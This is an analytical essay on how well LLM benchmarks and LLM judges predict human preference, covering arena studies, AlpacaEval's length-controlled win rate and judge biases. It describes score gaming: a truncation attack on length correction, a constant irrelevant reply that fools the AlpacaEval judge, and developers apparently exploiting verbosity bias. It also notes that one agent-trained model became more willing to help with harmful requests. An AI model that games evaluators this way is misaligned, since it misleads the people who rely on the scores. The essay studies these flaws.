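Larger Llama 2 models are generally better at most tasks. If people's ratings of career advice and accuracy on nutrition questions both rise at each step from 7 to 70 billion parameters, their rank correlation is exactly 1, whether or not knowledge of nutrition is related to giving good career advice. File size would also have a rank correlation of 1 with the ratings, even though it doesn't measure quality.

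Model size could also explain the exceptions. If larger models did worse on adversarial prompts, ratings in those categories would correlate negatively with every benchmark that improves with size. Differences in size alone could produce thousands of strong correlations, both positive and negative. The study includes no two models of the same size, so it cannot separate this effect from a real link between particular benchmarks and particular preferences.

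This makes the study less useful to developers. Someone choosing between a 7B and a 70B model from the same family can already guess which one people will prefer. Choosing between two 70B models is harder, and the study has no evidence on that.

Four data points are also very few. If two measures are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, then with four models every value of Pearson's r from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so a correlation above 0.8 occurs by chance one time in ten. The usual approximate confidence interval for r = 0.9 runs from −0.45 to 0.998. The 2,104 annotators and 8,800 correlations don't change this, since they all concern the same four models.

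The small number of models, rather than a property of language models, also explains why Schaeffer and colleagues found three patterns in the table of correlations. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a table into separate patterns. The number of non-zero singular values is the number of patterns needed to rebuild the table. They interpreted the three patterns as a general ability factor plus subtler ones related to safety, context and specialized knowledge.

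Any four models would have given three at most. To calculate Pearson's r, you first subtract a measure's average from its four scores. The four differences add up to zero, so once you know three of them, you know the fourth. After rescaling each set of differences so that their squares add up to 1, the correlation between a benchmark with differences u and a rating with differences v is

r = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + u₄v₄

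The 160 × 55 table is therefore a product of two smaller tables, each with only three independent columns or rows, so it can't have more than three non-zero singular values. Random numbers in place of the scores would also have produced three. The number of patterns comes from the study's design, though their relative strength depends on the data. The paper's appendix wrongly gives the limit as four, which makes the result of three look like a finding.

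### Predicting the model left out

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks could predict ratings that a formula had not yet seen. They set one model aside and used the other three to fit a formula of the form

predicted rating = constant + w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

with one weight for each benchmark. They applied the formula to the fourth model's scores, compared the prediction with its real rating, and repeated this until each model had been the one left out. The predictions mostly came close.

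A formula with about 150 weights can fit three models in infinitely many ways, so an exact fit to those three is unremarkable. Predicting the fourth model's rating does test the formula, but the test is easy. Suppose the 13B model is left out, and its benchmark scores all lie a quarter of the way from the 7B model's to the 34B model's. Every exact solution then predicts a rating a quarter of the way from the 7B model's rating to the 34B model's. If ratings rise smoothly with size, that will be about right, but so would a prediction from a line drawn through the ratings against size, without any benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report how accurate such a line would have been. They do warn that the small sample and the assumption of linearity may keep the result from holding for other models.

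### Ten models from the same base

A better test would compare models of equal size. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, fall 2026) did this as a by-product of an experiment in which ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could develop their own successors. The agents ran on leading models such as GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The base model, from NVIDIA, had 30 billion parameters and could continue a text but not hold a conversation, or even stop at the end of an answer. Each agent chose its own data and training methods, and had up to six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 of credit for calls to AI models.

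Model size cannot be the explanation, because all ten finished models have the same base. They differ only in how the agents trained and configured them.

Huang and colleagues ran 20 benchmarks on the results, 16 for capability and four for safety. To put different scales together, they measured how far each model had come from the base model toward NVIDIA's own finished version, called NVIDIA Instruct:

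progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (Instruct score − base score)

On GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA Instruct scored 66.0, and the model that GPT-6 Astra trained scored 46.0. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained therefore gained 31.4 of the 51.4 points separating the base model from NVIDIA Instruct, so its progress was 61%. Each model's summary score is its median progress over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct beat the base model by more than 10 points.

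The human ratings came from a small copy of Chatbot Arena, open for four days to online visitors and attendees of COLM 2026, a language-model conference. Voters could write their own question or take one from a bank. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed checks such as whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. The ratings use 795 of these and exclude comparisons in which the models could search the web.

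The table gives rank correlations with the unadjusted ratings across the ten models. The paper does not report the correlation for MMLU-Pro, but it can be calculated from the scores and ratings the paper lists.

| Benchmark | Task | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Answer 1,022 user requests, graded by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Beat a baseline's answers to 504 prompts before an LLM judge | 0.85 |
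| SciCode | Write scientific code | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| Median progress | 12 benchmarks combined | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer 12,032 multiple-choice questions | 0.26 |
| AIME 2026 | Solve 30 competition math problems | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Solve 33 competition math problems | −0.30 |

With ten models, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it is above about 0.65 or below about −0.65. The correlation for median progress is significant at 0.73, but its approximate interval is wide, from 0.19 to 0.93. Adjusting the ratings for answer length and formatting barely changes it, to 0.72. About one in 20 unrelated benchmarks would also reach significance by chance, so a single value just above 0.65 would be weak evidence of a real relationship.

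This is stronger evidence than the Llama 2 study that benchmarks can predict preference, because model size can't explain the result. It also shows a much bigger difference in how well each kind of benchmark predicts preference. WildBench ranked every model within one place of its position among voters. WildBench had an advantage because its prompts and most of the arena's question bank both come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Even so, grading whole answers to ordinary requests clearly predicted preference better here than counting correct answers to math problems.

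The result in math is poor partly because the problems were too hard. All but one of the models scored 20% or less on AIME and under 13% on HMMT. With scores bunched near zero, the models' order depended on a handful of problems.

That explanation doesn't work for MMLU-Pro, a very long test on which the ten models scored between 55% and 71%. Much of its low correlation comes from one model, which Meta's agent, Muse Spark 1.3, trained on long written-out reasoning. That model got the best scores of the ten on both MMLU-Pro and AIME but finished ninth in the unadjusted ratings. The arena hid its reasoning from voters, and in 8.6% of answers the reasoning used up the whole length limit, so the site had to prompt the model for a final answer. Leaving out this model raises MMLU-Pro's correlation from 0.26 to 0.60, but a developer choosing the model with the highest MMLU-Pro score would still have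 chosen this low-rated one.

GPQA's correlation with voters' ratings is 0.77, but it falls to 0.64 without two models that usually omitted a required line from their answers. GPQA's scoring program accepts an answer only if the last line has the form "Answer: X". The model trained by StepFun's agent omitted that line from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below blind guessing. The Muse-trained model omitted it from 1,335, often because its reasoning never finished. Voters also rated both models low, so the missing lines raised the correlation even though they don't measure knowledge of science.

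The ten models had more basic faults than commercial products usually do. Some cut their answers off early, and others gave very short ones. Such faults lower both a model's rating from voters and its benchmark scores, so the correlations may be higher than they would be among ten polished assistants. A model's typical answer length correlated at 0.78 with its rating, slightly above the median correlation for 12 benchmarks.

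### Estonian speakers and programmers

Both of these studies tested English-speaking chatbots on general requests. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) built seven tests from Estonian sources, without machine translation, and ran them on 26 chat models. Their human comparison covers only 12 of the models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet down to small open models such as Gemma 2 9B. Volunteers compared pairs of answers to 57 open questions, 47 translated from MT-Bench and ten specific to Estonia.

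The best predictor was a set of 1,614 multiple-choice questions from Estonian state exams, the most similar of the seven tests to ARC and MMLU. Its Pearson correlation with the human win rates was 0.86. The correlation was 0.80 for matching definitions to words, 0.48 for grammar correction and 0.44 for news summaries. With only 12 models, the approximate intervals are 0.56 to 0.96 for the exams and −0.18 to 0.81 for the summaries, so the order of the tests is uncertain.

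The summary test is questionable in any case. Its score measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a single human-written one, and all but one of the 12 models scored between 0.11 and 0.14. Gemma 2 9B, which the volunteers liked least, scored higher than DeepSeek V3, their second favorite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, matched the volunteers' preferences much better. It compared the same kind of answers under the same rules, and its win rates correlated with theirs at 0.94.

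The exam result supports the view that multiple-choice tests can predict preference, though as usual the correlation depends partly on the wide range of models tested. The three models that the volunteers rated lowest also scored far below the rest on the exams. Among the other nine, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.5. For example, GPT-4o scored 90% on the exams and Gemma 2 27B scored 76%, but the volunteers preferred Gemma.

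Translating a test probably makes it worse at predicting how people rank models. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite a Korean study in which a test written in Korean had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human rankings, compared with 0.86 for a translated MMLU. They also cite a Chinese comparison in which the correlations were 0.68 for a local test and 0.47 to 0.49 for translated ones.

The least favorable result for static benchmarks comes from programmers' votes. *Copilot Arena* (2025) compares votes on code from ten models with three coding benchmarks, each of which had scores for at least eight of the models. For most of the benchmarks, the rank correlation with the votes was 0.1 or lower. For Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, it was 0.62. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini tended to do better on the benchmarks than in the votes. The paper's explanation, that the programmers' tasks were unlike those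 in the benchmarks, is plausible. But with eight models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.1 runs from about −0.65 to 0.75, so a benchmark could still be a useful predictor of programmers' preferences.

### Ranking models and tracking one model's improvement

The correlations so far describe how well a benchmark ranks different models. Developers often also want to know whether this month's version of a model is better than last month's. The second stage of *RSI Arena* is one of the very few sources of data on this.

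Each agent received the votes on its own model, with the questions and both answers, and had three more days to improve the model. Huang and colleagues then repeated the benchmarks and opened a new arena. Voters never compared the old models directly with the new ones, so both arenas included NVIDIA Instruct, which stayed the same, as a fixed reference. A model's improvement is the change in the gap between its rating and NVIDIA Instruct's, with both ratings adjusted for length and formatting.

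Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap, and the median gain was 28 points. Median benchmark progress rose for six, and the typical change was only 2 percentage points. The rank correlation between the two changes was −0.19, so the models that gained most on benchmarks were not the ones that gained most with voters.

The two largest mismatches have simple explanations. The model from DeepSeek's agent gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of benchmark progress. Its typical answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508 after the second stage (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). The model from MiniMax's agent gained 68 rating points while its benchmark progress fell by 18, mostly because it had stopped ending answers in the required format. On GPQA Diamond, the number of answers without the "Answer:" line rose from 80 to 1,435. MiniMax's agent hadn't trained on the votes at all.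 Its model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, which can't be seen from the rating gain.

A poor choice of the 12 benchmarks may not fully explain these results. WildBench still ranked the models fairly well in the second arena, with a correlation of 0.79, but it was little better than the others at tracking improvement. The scores and ratings that Huang and colleagues list give a correlation of about 0.26 between changes in WildBench score and changes in rating, and about the same for Arena-Hard. The two benchmarks that best matched voters' preferences among models therefore did not reliably show which models had improved.

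Noise accounts for some of this. A change is the difference between two ratings, so it has the errors of both. The Grok-trained model's rating changed by 10 points. Its 95% margin was about 48 points in the first arena and 39 in the second, so the margin on the change is √(48² + 39²), or about 62 points, before adding any error in the reference. Six of the ten models' ratings changed by less than 50 points. Error in the rating of the reference, NVIDIA Instruct, shifts all ten changes by the same amount, so it makes the overall improvement uncertain but can't affect the correlation.

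With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.19 between benchmark gains and rating gains runs from about −0.73 to 0.50. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate positive correlation, but hard to reconcile with one as strong as the 0.95 that WildBench had across models.

Even with perfect measurements, though, agreement across models would not guarantee agreement about improvements. Here are three invented models, before and after further training.

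| Model | Benchmark before | Rating before | Benchmark after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1000 | 43% | 990 |
| B | 55% | 1060 | 58% | 1050 |
| C | 70% | 1120 | 73% | 1110 |

The benchmark ranks the three models in the same order as users do, both before and after the models were changed, so the rank correlation across models is 1 each time. But the changes raised each model's benchmark score by 3 points and lowered its user rating by 10, so a developer who relied on the correlation would have released three models that users rated lower than the originals.

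*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a psychological example of this problem. People who are quicker at mental tasks also tend to be more accurate, but a person who hurries makes more mistakes. The differences between people come largely from general ability, which improves both speed and accuracy. Within one person, ability barely changes, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy remains. *Repeated Measures Correlation*, a paper on a statistical method for such data, uses invented data to show that the same overall trend can occur with a perfect positive correlation within each person, a perfect negative one, or none.

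A competently trained model usually does better than a poorly trained one both on benchmarks and in conversation, so benchmark scores and user ratings correlate across models. But a particular round of further training may change only the length of the answers or the format of the last line. Whether scores and ratings then move in the same direction depends on what changed.

Developers can ask people to compare two versions of a model directly, which avoids subtracting one noisy rating from another. In *EstLLM* (2026), a project at the University of Tartu and elsewhere to improve open models' Estonian, 74 Estonian speakers judged pairs of models on 80 two-turn conversations. The models in each pair differed in one training decision.

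For one of these decisions, the benchmark results matched the annotators' preferences. The developers took the difference between the original Llama 3.1 and its chat version and added half of it to their own model. This raised the model's benchmark scores, and the annotators significantly preferred the result in every category.

Benchmark scores and human ratings led to different conclusions about the training data. One version of the model was trained on Estonian text alone and another on a mix of Estonian, English and code. The mixed version did better on Estonian benchmarks and far better on English ones, where it averaged 66.5 against 45.2. The annotators had no significant overall preference, and favored the mixed version only for following a series of instructions. They judged only Estonian conversations, so the Estonian-only version's much lower English scores could hardly have affected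 their ratings. Eighty conversations might also have been too few to detect a small difference in Estonian.

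## Experiments on answer length in AlpacaEval

A developer can change a model's AlpacaEval score without changing the model, by adding one sentence to the prompt. Dubois and colleagues ran six models on the 805 instructions with the usual prompt, with the added request "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary. Every model's raw win rate was highest for the detailed answers and lowest for the concise ones. Here are the rates for four of the six models.

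| Model | Told to be concise | No added request | Told to be verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo is AlpacaEval's baseline, so the first row compares the model's answers with its own ordinary answers. Its knowledge is the same in all three runs, but its score varies by 41 points. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's score above that of the original GPT-4, which scored 23.6% without that request.

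A developer who wants a better score could put such a request in the model's default prompt. Training can have the same effect, perhaps unintentionally. Developers often train chat models on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 widely used collections of such pairs and found that the preferred answers were generally longer.

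Reward models, which learn from these pairs and then guide training, learn the same preference. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had one reward model score three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer scored 4.48, and a copy with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement" scored 4.47. Adding a few words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. Even leading reward models picked the correct answer only 46.6% of the time, which is below chance, when the wrong one had the more attractive length and formatting.

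### Estimating the length effect and removing it

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They estimate it with a logistic regression, which adds up several influences and converts the sum into a probability. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, the formula is

P(judge prefers m) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

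where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The function gives 50% when the sum is zero, and approaches 0% or 100% when the sum is far below or above zero.

The model term is θₘ − θ_b, the difference in general strength between the two models. It is the same for all 805 instructions.

The length term is

φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

The length difference is the length of the new model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing this difference by its standard deviation puts it on a common scale. The function tanh flattens at 1 and −1, so the first few hundred extra characters count much more than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference, and is negative if the judge prefers shorter answers.

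The instruction term is (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ. The value γₓ describes how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values let that difficulty affect some models more than others. A baseline that is especially good at code, for example, is harder to beat on coding requests. Including this term makes the estimates of the other two terms more precise.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit the formula to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero, and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

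Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8 and an instruction term of zero, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the sum is 0.21 and the judge prefers the model's answer 55% of the time. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the judge prefers the model's answer 40% of the time, so the model beats the baseline only because its answer is longer. An even longer answer would help little, since the win rate is 59% at a gap of two standard deviations and 60% at three.

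The corrected score still has the properties of a win rate. A baseline compared with itself gets exactly 50%, because the differences in strength and length are both zero. If the two models swap roles, every term changes sign, and since logistic(−z) = 1 − logistic(z), the two win rates add to 100%. In the example, the baseline's raw rate against the model is 45% and its controlled rate is 60%. The fitted values can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, even if the judge never compared them.

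Dubois and colleagues first fit all the models together, with the weight on difficulty fixed at 1, to estimate the 805 values of γ. They then keep those values and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, using that model's own 805 verdicts, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change other models' scores. The estimate of φ therefore depends on how one model's results vary from instruction to instruction. If a model's answers are almost always much shorter than the baseline's, there is little evidence about how it would score at equal length.

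Finally, the regression uses regularization, a small penalty on large values of φ. When strength and length could both explain a model's wins or losses, the penalty makes the regression attribute more of the result to strength.

### What length control changed

Length control made the scores much less sensitive to the added requests, at least for two of the models. The last two columns give the gap in percentage points between the verbose and concise versions.

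| Model | Controlled, concise | Controlled, no request | Controlled, verbose | Raw gap | Controlled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 41.4 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 5.4 | 6.2 |
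| Alpaca 7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Dubois and colleagues summarize this with the standard deviation of a model's three scores relative to their size, which fell from 25% to 10% on average. That is a fair summary of relative changes, but it doesn't show how uneven the improvement was. Most of the gap disappeared for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. It shrank by only a fifth for Claude 2.1, and it grew for the two weakest models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. Those two models' scores also rose, so in relative terms GPT-3.5 Turbo varied less than before, but Alpaca 7B varied slightly more.

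Claude 2.1 could therefore still gain five points by being verbose, enough to match the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a fuller answer can be better, and some may be a length effect that the regression missed.

The leaderboard changed a good deal. The baseline's answers average 2,049 characters, and models that write much less than that tended to gain.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Change in rank |
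|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral variant | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Snorkel's Mistral variant, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

Before the correction for length, Snorkel's system, which picks the best of 16 attempts at each answer, ranked above Claude 3 Opus. Afterward it was ten points behind. The models that lost the most were mostly open models trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues see this as consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, though the same pattern would appear if the training data had simply taught the models to write more.

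The new ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, with Spearman's ρ rising from 0.94 to 0.98. For 38 models, a ρ of 0.94 corresponds to squared rank differences that add up to about 550, so a typical model is nearly four places away from its arena rank. At 0.98, the sum is about 180 and a typical model is about two places away.

The evidence for an improvement is decent but not conclusive. Dubois and colleagues resampled the data to test how easily chance could produce the difference and got p = 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also recommended this correction after comparing several against the arena ratings, which makes its figure slightly too favorable. LMSYS later got 0.91 on a different set of models.

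### Other corrections and a truncation attack

Two simpler corrections already existed. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and kept the one that worked best.

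"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also tested how easily a developer could manipulate each method. The attack cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters each, except the few that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers should score very low on any sensible measure, and its raw win rate was only 3.7%.

| Method | Points gained by the attack | Variation across the three requests | Spearman's ρ with Chatbot Arena |
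|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

(The 26% here and the 25% above are the same quantity, which the paper reports both ways.)

An invented example shows why the balanced method fails so badly. Suppose 40 of the 805 answers are left uncut, all slightly longer than the baseline's, and the judge prefers 80% of them. The other 765 are cut to a few characters and always lose. The raw win rate is 4%, but the balanced method gives 40% because it averages 80% for the longer answers with 0% for the shorter ones.

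The regression has a milder version of the same weakness. In the doctored data, the model loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever it is about as long as the baseline's. The regression therefore attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were about as long as the baseline's. The attack raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9% without regularization and to 12.2% with it, which is still more than three times the original score.

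The length-normalized score is a reasonable alternative because it is less vulnerable and correlates nearly as well with the arena. Its main drawback is that it is no longer a win rate. Two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100%, so a score of 30% is harder to interpret.

### Length can also mean content

Zeroing the length term makes sense if length is unrelated to quality, but the two are often related. Suppose someone asks what to pack for a week in the mountains, and one answer mentions a water filter that the other omits. The first answer is longer because it contains more useful advice, and a judge can reasonably prefer it. The regression does not distinguish this from a preference for padding, so zeroing the length term removes both effects.

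Dubois and colleagues describe the method in terms of causal inference. A model affects the verdict directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length. Setting the length difference to zero is meant to leave only the direct effect. This assumes that the indirect effect is unwanted and that nothing else affects both an answer's length and its chances of winning. A model that writes at length about subjects it knows well and briefly about those it doesn't would violate the second assumption, and the truncation attack is an extreme case of this.

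To test whether the judge favors length itself, Hu and colleagues pasted together three copies of each GPT-4 answer. The judge preferred the single copy more than half the time. Prompts that asked for long answers full of loosely related material also produced win rates well below 50%. The judge did prefer answers that were longer because they contained more detail. Hu and colleagues concluded that length matters mainly because longer answers usually carry more information. The results fit that conclusion, but triple repetition is such an obvious fault that the experiment doesn't rule out a preference for subtler padding.

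The judge's preference for longer answers also has a limit. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for answers of set lengths and compared them with its ordinary answers, which average 364 words. The raw win rate was 21% for answers of about 146 words, rose to 71% at 708 words, and fell to 67% at 913.

Twenty-five people who worked or did research in the tech industry and knew language models well then rated the answers. They compared three sets of GPT-4 answers with the ordinary AlpacaEval baseline: concise answers, detailed answers, and answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together. In a second round, they compared the same GPT-4 answers with baseline answers of similar length.

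| GPT-4's answers | Human raters | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Human raters, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The raw win rate was much closer than the length-controlled rate to the raters' first-round preferences, and this held when Hu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Across the nine comparisons, the raw rate differed from the human figure by 4 points on average and the length-controlled rate by 14. Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is an unreliable way to measure what people prefer.

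Judging the method against the first column is partly unfair, because it estimates what would happen at equal length. The last column is a better test. Against that column, the estimates are reasonably accurate for detailed answers, with errors of 2 to 3 points for all three models, but poor for concise ones. For Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, the controlled rates were 26% and 31%, while raters who saw answers of similar length preferred the concise version only 7% and 9% of the time. Any two answers under 200 words counted as similar in length, so part of that error may come from comparing very short answers with merely short ones. But a regression would also be expected to make such errors when it has almost no examples of the concise model writing a full-length answer.

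Hu and colleagues propose a different solution, AdapAlpaca. It keeps five baseline answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, and compares each new answer with the baseline in the same range. The judge's win rates then came within about a point of the human win rates for all three models. The method doesn't use regression, so it doesn't have to extrapolate. However, it needs five sets of baseline answers, and a model asked for 900 words on a simple question may write a worse answer than it normally would.

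Length matching also helps show how much of a training method's gain comes from longer answers. Tülu 2 70B is an open model trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The training lengthened its typical answer from 184 words to 267 and raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. Against baselines of similar length, the gain was 7.0 points. The same comparison reduced the 7B version's gain from 4.7 points to 3.2. Length therefore accounted for about a sixth of the improvement in the 70B model and a third in the 7B model.

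### Why removing length can help when voters like it too

People prefer longer answers as well. In the human judgments behind the first version of AlpacaEval, crowdworkers chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the two differed by more than 30 characters, according to AlpacaEval's documentation. Its GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority on 62.2% of comparisons, nearly as often as a single person did.

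Removing the judge's preference for longer answers can improve its agreement with voters even if they share that preference, provided the judge's is sufficiently stronger. Suppose quality and length are unrelated across models and vary by the same amount. The judge scores each model by quality + length, while voters score by quality + 0.3 × length. The correlation between the two scores is 0.88. Removing length from the judge's score raises the correlation to 0.96, because the judge's excess weight on length was a larger error than ignoring length.

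If the voters' weight is 0.7 instead, correcting for length lowers the correlation from 0.98 to 0.82. The break-even weight in this example is about 0.41. So the improvement Dubois and colleagues found suggests that, across those 38 models, arena voters cared about length well under half as much as the judge did.

This is hard to reconcile with the crowdworkers' 64% against the judge's 68%. The models may have changed. Dubois and colleagues say that AlpacaEval originally had no length correction because the human annotators had similar biases, and that the problem emerged once the benchmark became a public leaderboard that developers could aim at. If some developers lengthen their models' answers without improving them, length becomes a worse guide to quality than it was in the original data. The crowdworkers may also have been unusual. There were only 16 of them, and AlpacaEval's developers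 say in its documentation that they suspect the way they collected the judgments led the crowdworkers to prefer longer answers.

A bias toward length damages a ranking only if some models consistently write more than others. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, found that every judge it tested favored the longer answer when people had called a tie. The ranking from its GPT-4o judge still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking, because the bias mostly affected close calls and did not favor particular models. In AlpacaEval, the bias did favor particular models, because average answer length ranged from about 1,100 to 2,600 characters among the leading entries in March 2024.

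*PARIKSHA* (2024), a large comparison of human and model judgments in several languages, found that people favored longer answers slightly more than the judging models did. In a setting like that, removing the effect of length from the judge's score could easily reduce its agreement with people. If voters reward length for its own sake, a benchmark that matches their votes has the same bias. LMSYS (2024) later offered a version of the arena ranking that adjusts the human votes for length and formatting.

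Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* says it is unclear whether longer answers add anything useful in practice, and a correlation with votes can't show whether they serve people better.

### High scores that have nothing to do with length

Length control does not correct for other ways to get a high score from the judge model. In the most extreme example, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a program that gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. They report in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. Among models, GPT-4o had the highest score the maintainers had verified, 57.5%. The same kind of program also scored among the best models on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

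No human voter would choose such a reply, so this result shows a security problem in the judge and has little bearing on how well honestly obtained scores track user preference. But a high score is not evidence of quality unless someone has looked at the answers. AlpacaEval's maintainers offer to generate and grade a model's answers themselves, but only for models in the top five.

The ordinary entries near the top raise a more practical doubt. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, lists the highest-scoring community submissions on the last official leaderboard. One of them, a version of Gemma 2 9B that developers had trained further on preferences, had a length-controlled win rate of 76.7%, about 19 points above GPT-4o's.

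Users probably wouldn't prefer a nine-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o by anything like that margin, though it may have been better on these simple instructions. Length can't explain the score, since the raw win rate was almost the same, at 77.8%. More likely, the training moved the model's answers toward other features that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly. These may include lists and style. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the earlier GPT-4 judge chose answers with lists 69% of the time, compared with 61% for people, and automatic judges tend to give style more weight than facts.

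Dubois and colleagues calculated the 0.98 correlation using models from before March 2024. Every later submission came from a developer who could have known exactly what the judge rewarded. A correlation measured before developers start optimizing for a benchmark can be far too high for later models.

A judge's preference for its own answers seems to be a smaller problem. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. Yet all three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. The five models differed clearly in strength, so self-preference could still affect the ranking of closely matched models.

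### Newer judges and an old leaderboard

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 almost always chose the longer of two answers by the same model to the same creative prompt when the answers differed greatly in length, but models used as judges in 2026 behave differently.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven LLM judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then altered one answer and counted how many verdicts changed. They subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the same pair again without altering it. Two judges dated from the period of AlpacaEval's leaderboard, and five were 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

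GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred padded answers, but all five newer judges marked them down, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore length. They even rejected a better answer because it was padded. The order of the two answers changed 37% and 21% of the verdicts by the two older judges, but at most 6% of those by any newer judge.

The newer judges still show other biases. They turned against better answers that had been given an emotional tone or an invented citation. Lukassen and colleagues point out that distrusting an invented citation may be sensible, and that rewriting an answer in an angry or cheerful tone may also make it less clear. Without human verdicts on the same altered answers, nobody can say how far these judges' choices differ from those users would make.

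Recent judges differ in how they treat padding, so a developer can't assume that a new judge is or isn't biased toward longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five models, including a version of Llama, clearly favored artificially lengthened answers, while GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one, as they should. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns that other tasks or grading instructions could give a different result.

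The regression could correct for a judge that scores longer answers lower, because φ would be negative. But a new judge would need a new comparison with human votes, because the 0.98 correlation was measured with GPT-4 Turbo judging models from early 2024 and before.

AlpacaEval's leaderboard still depends on that judge. According to Klu, the maintainers last updated the leaderboard on December 27, 2024, so it includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. In August 2025 they added GPT-4.1 to the toolkit as an optional judge, but its scores are not comparable with the published ones.

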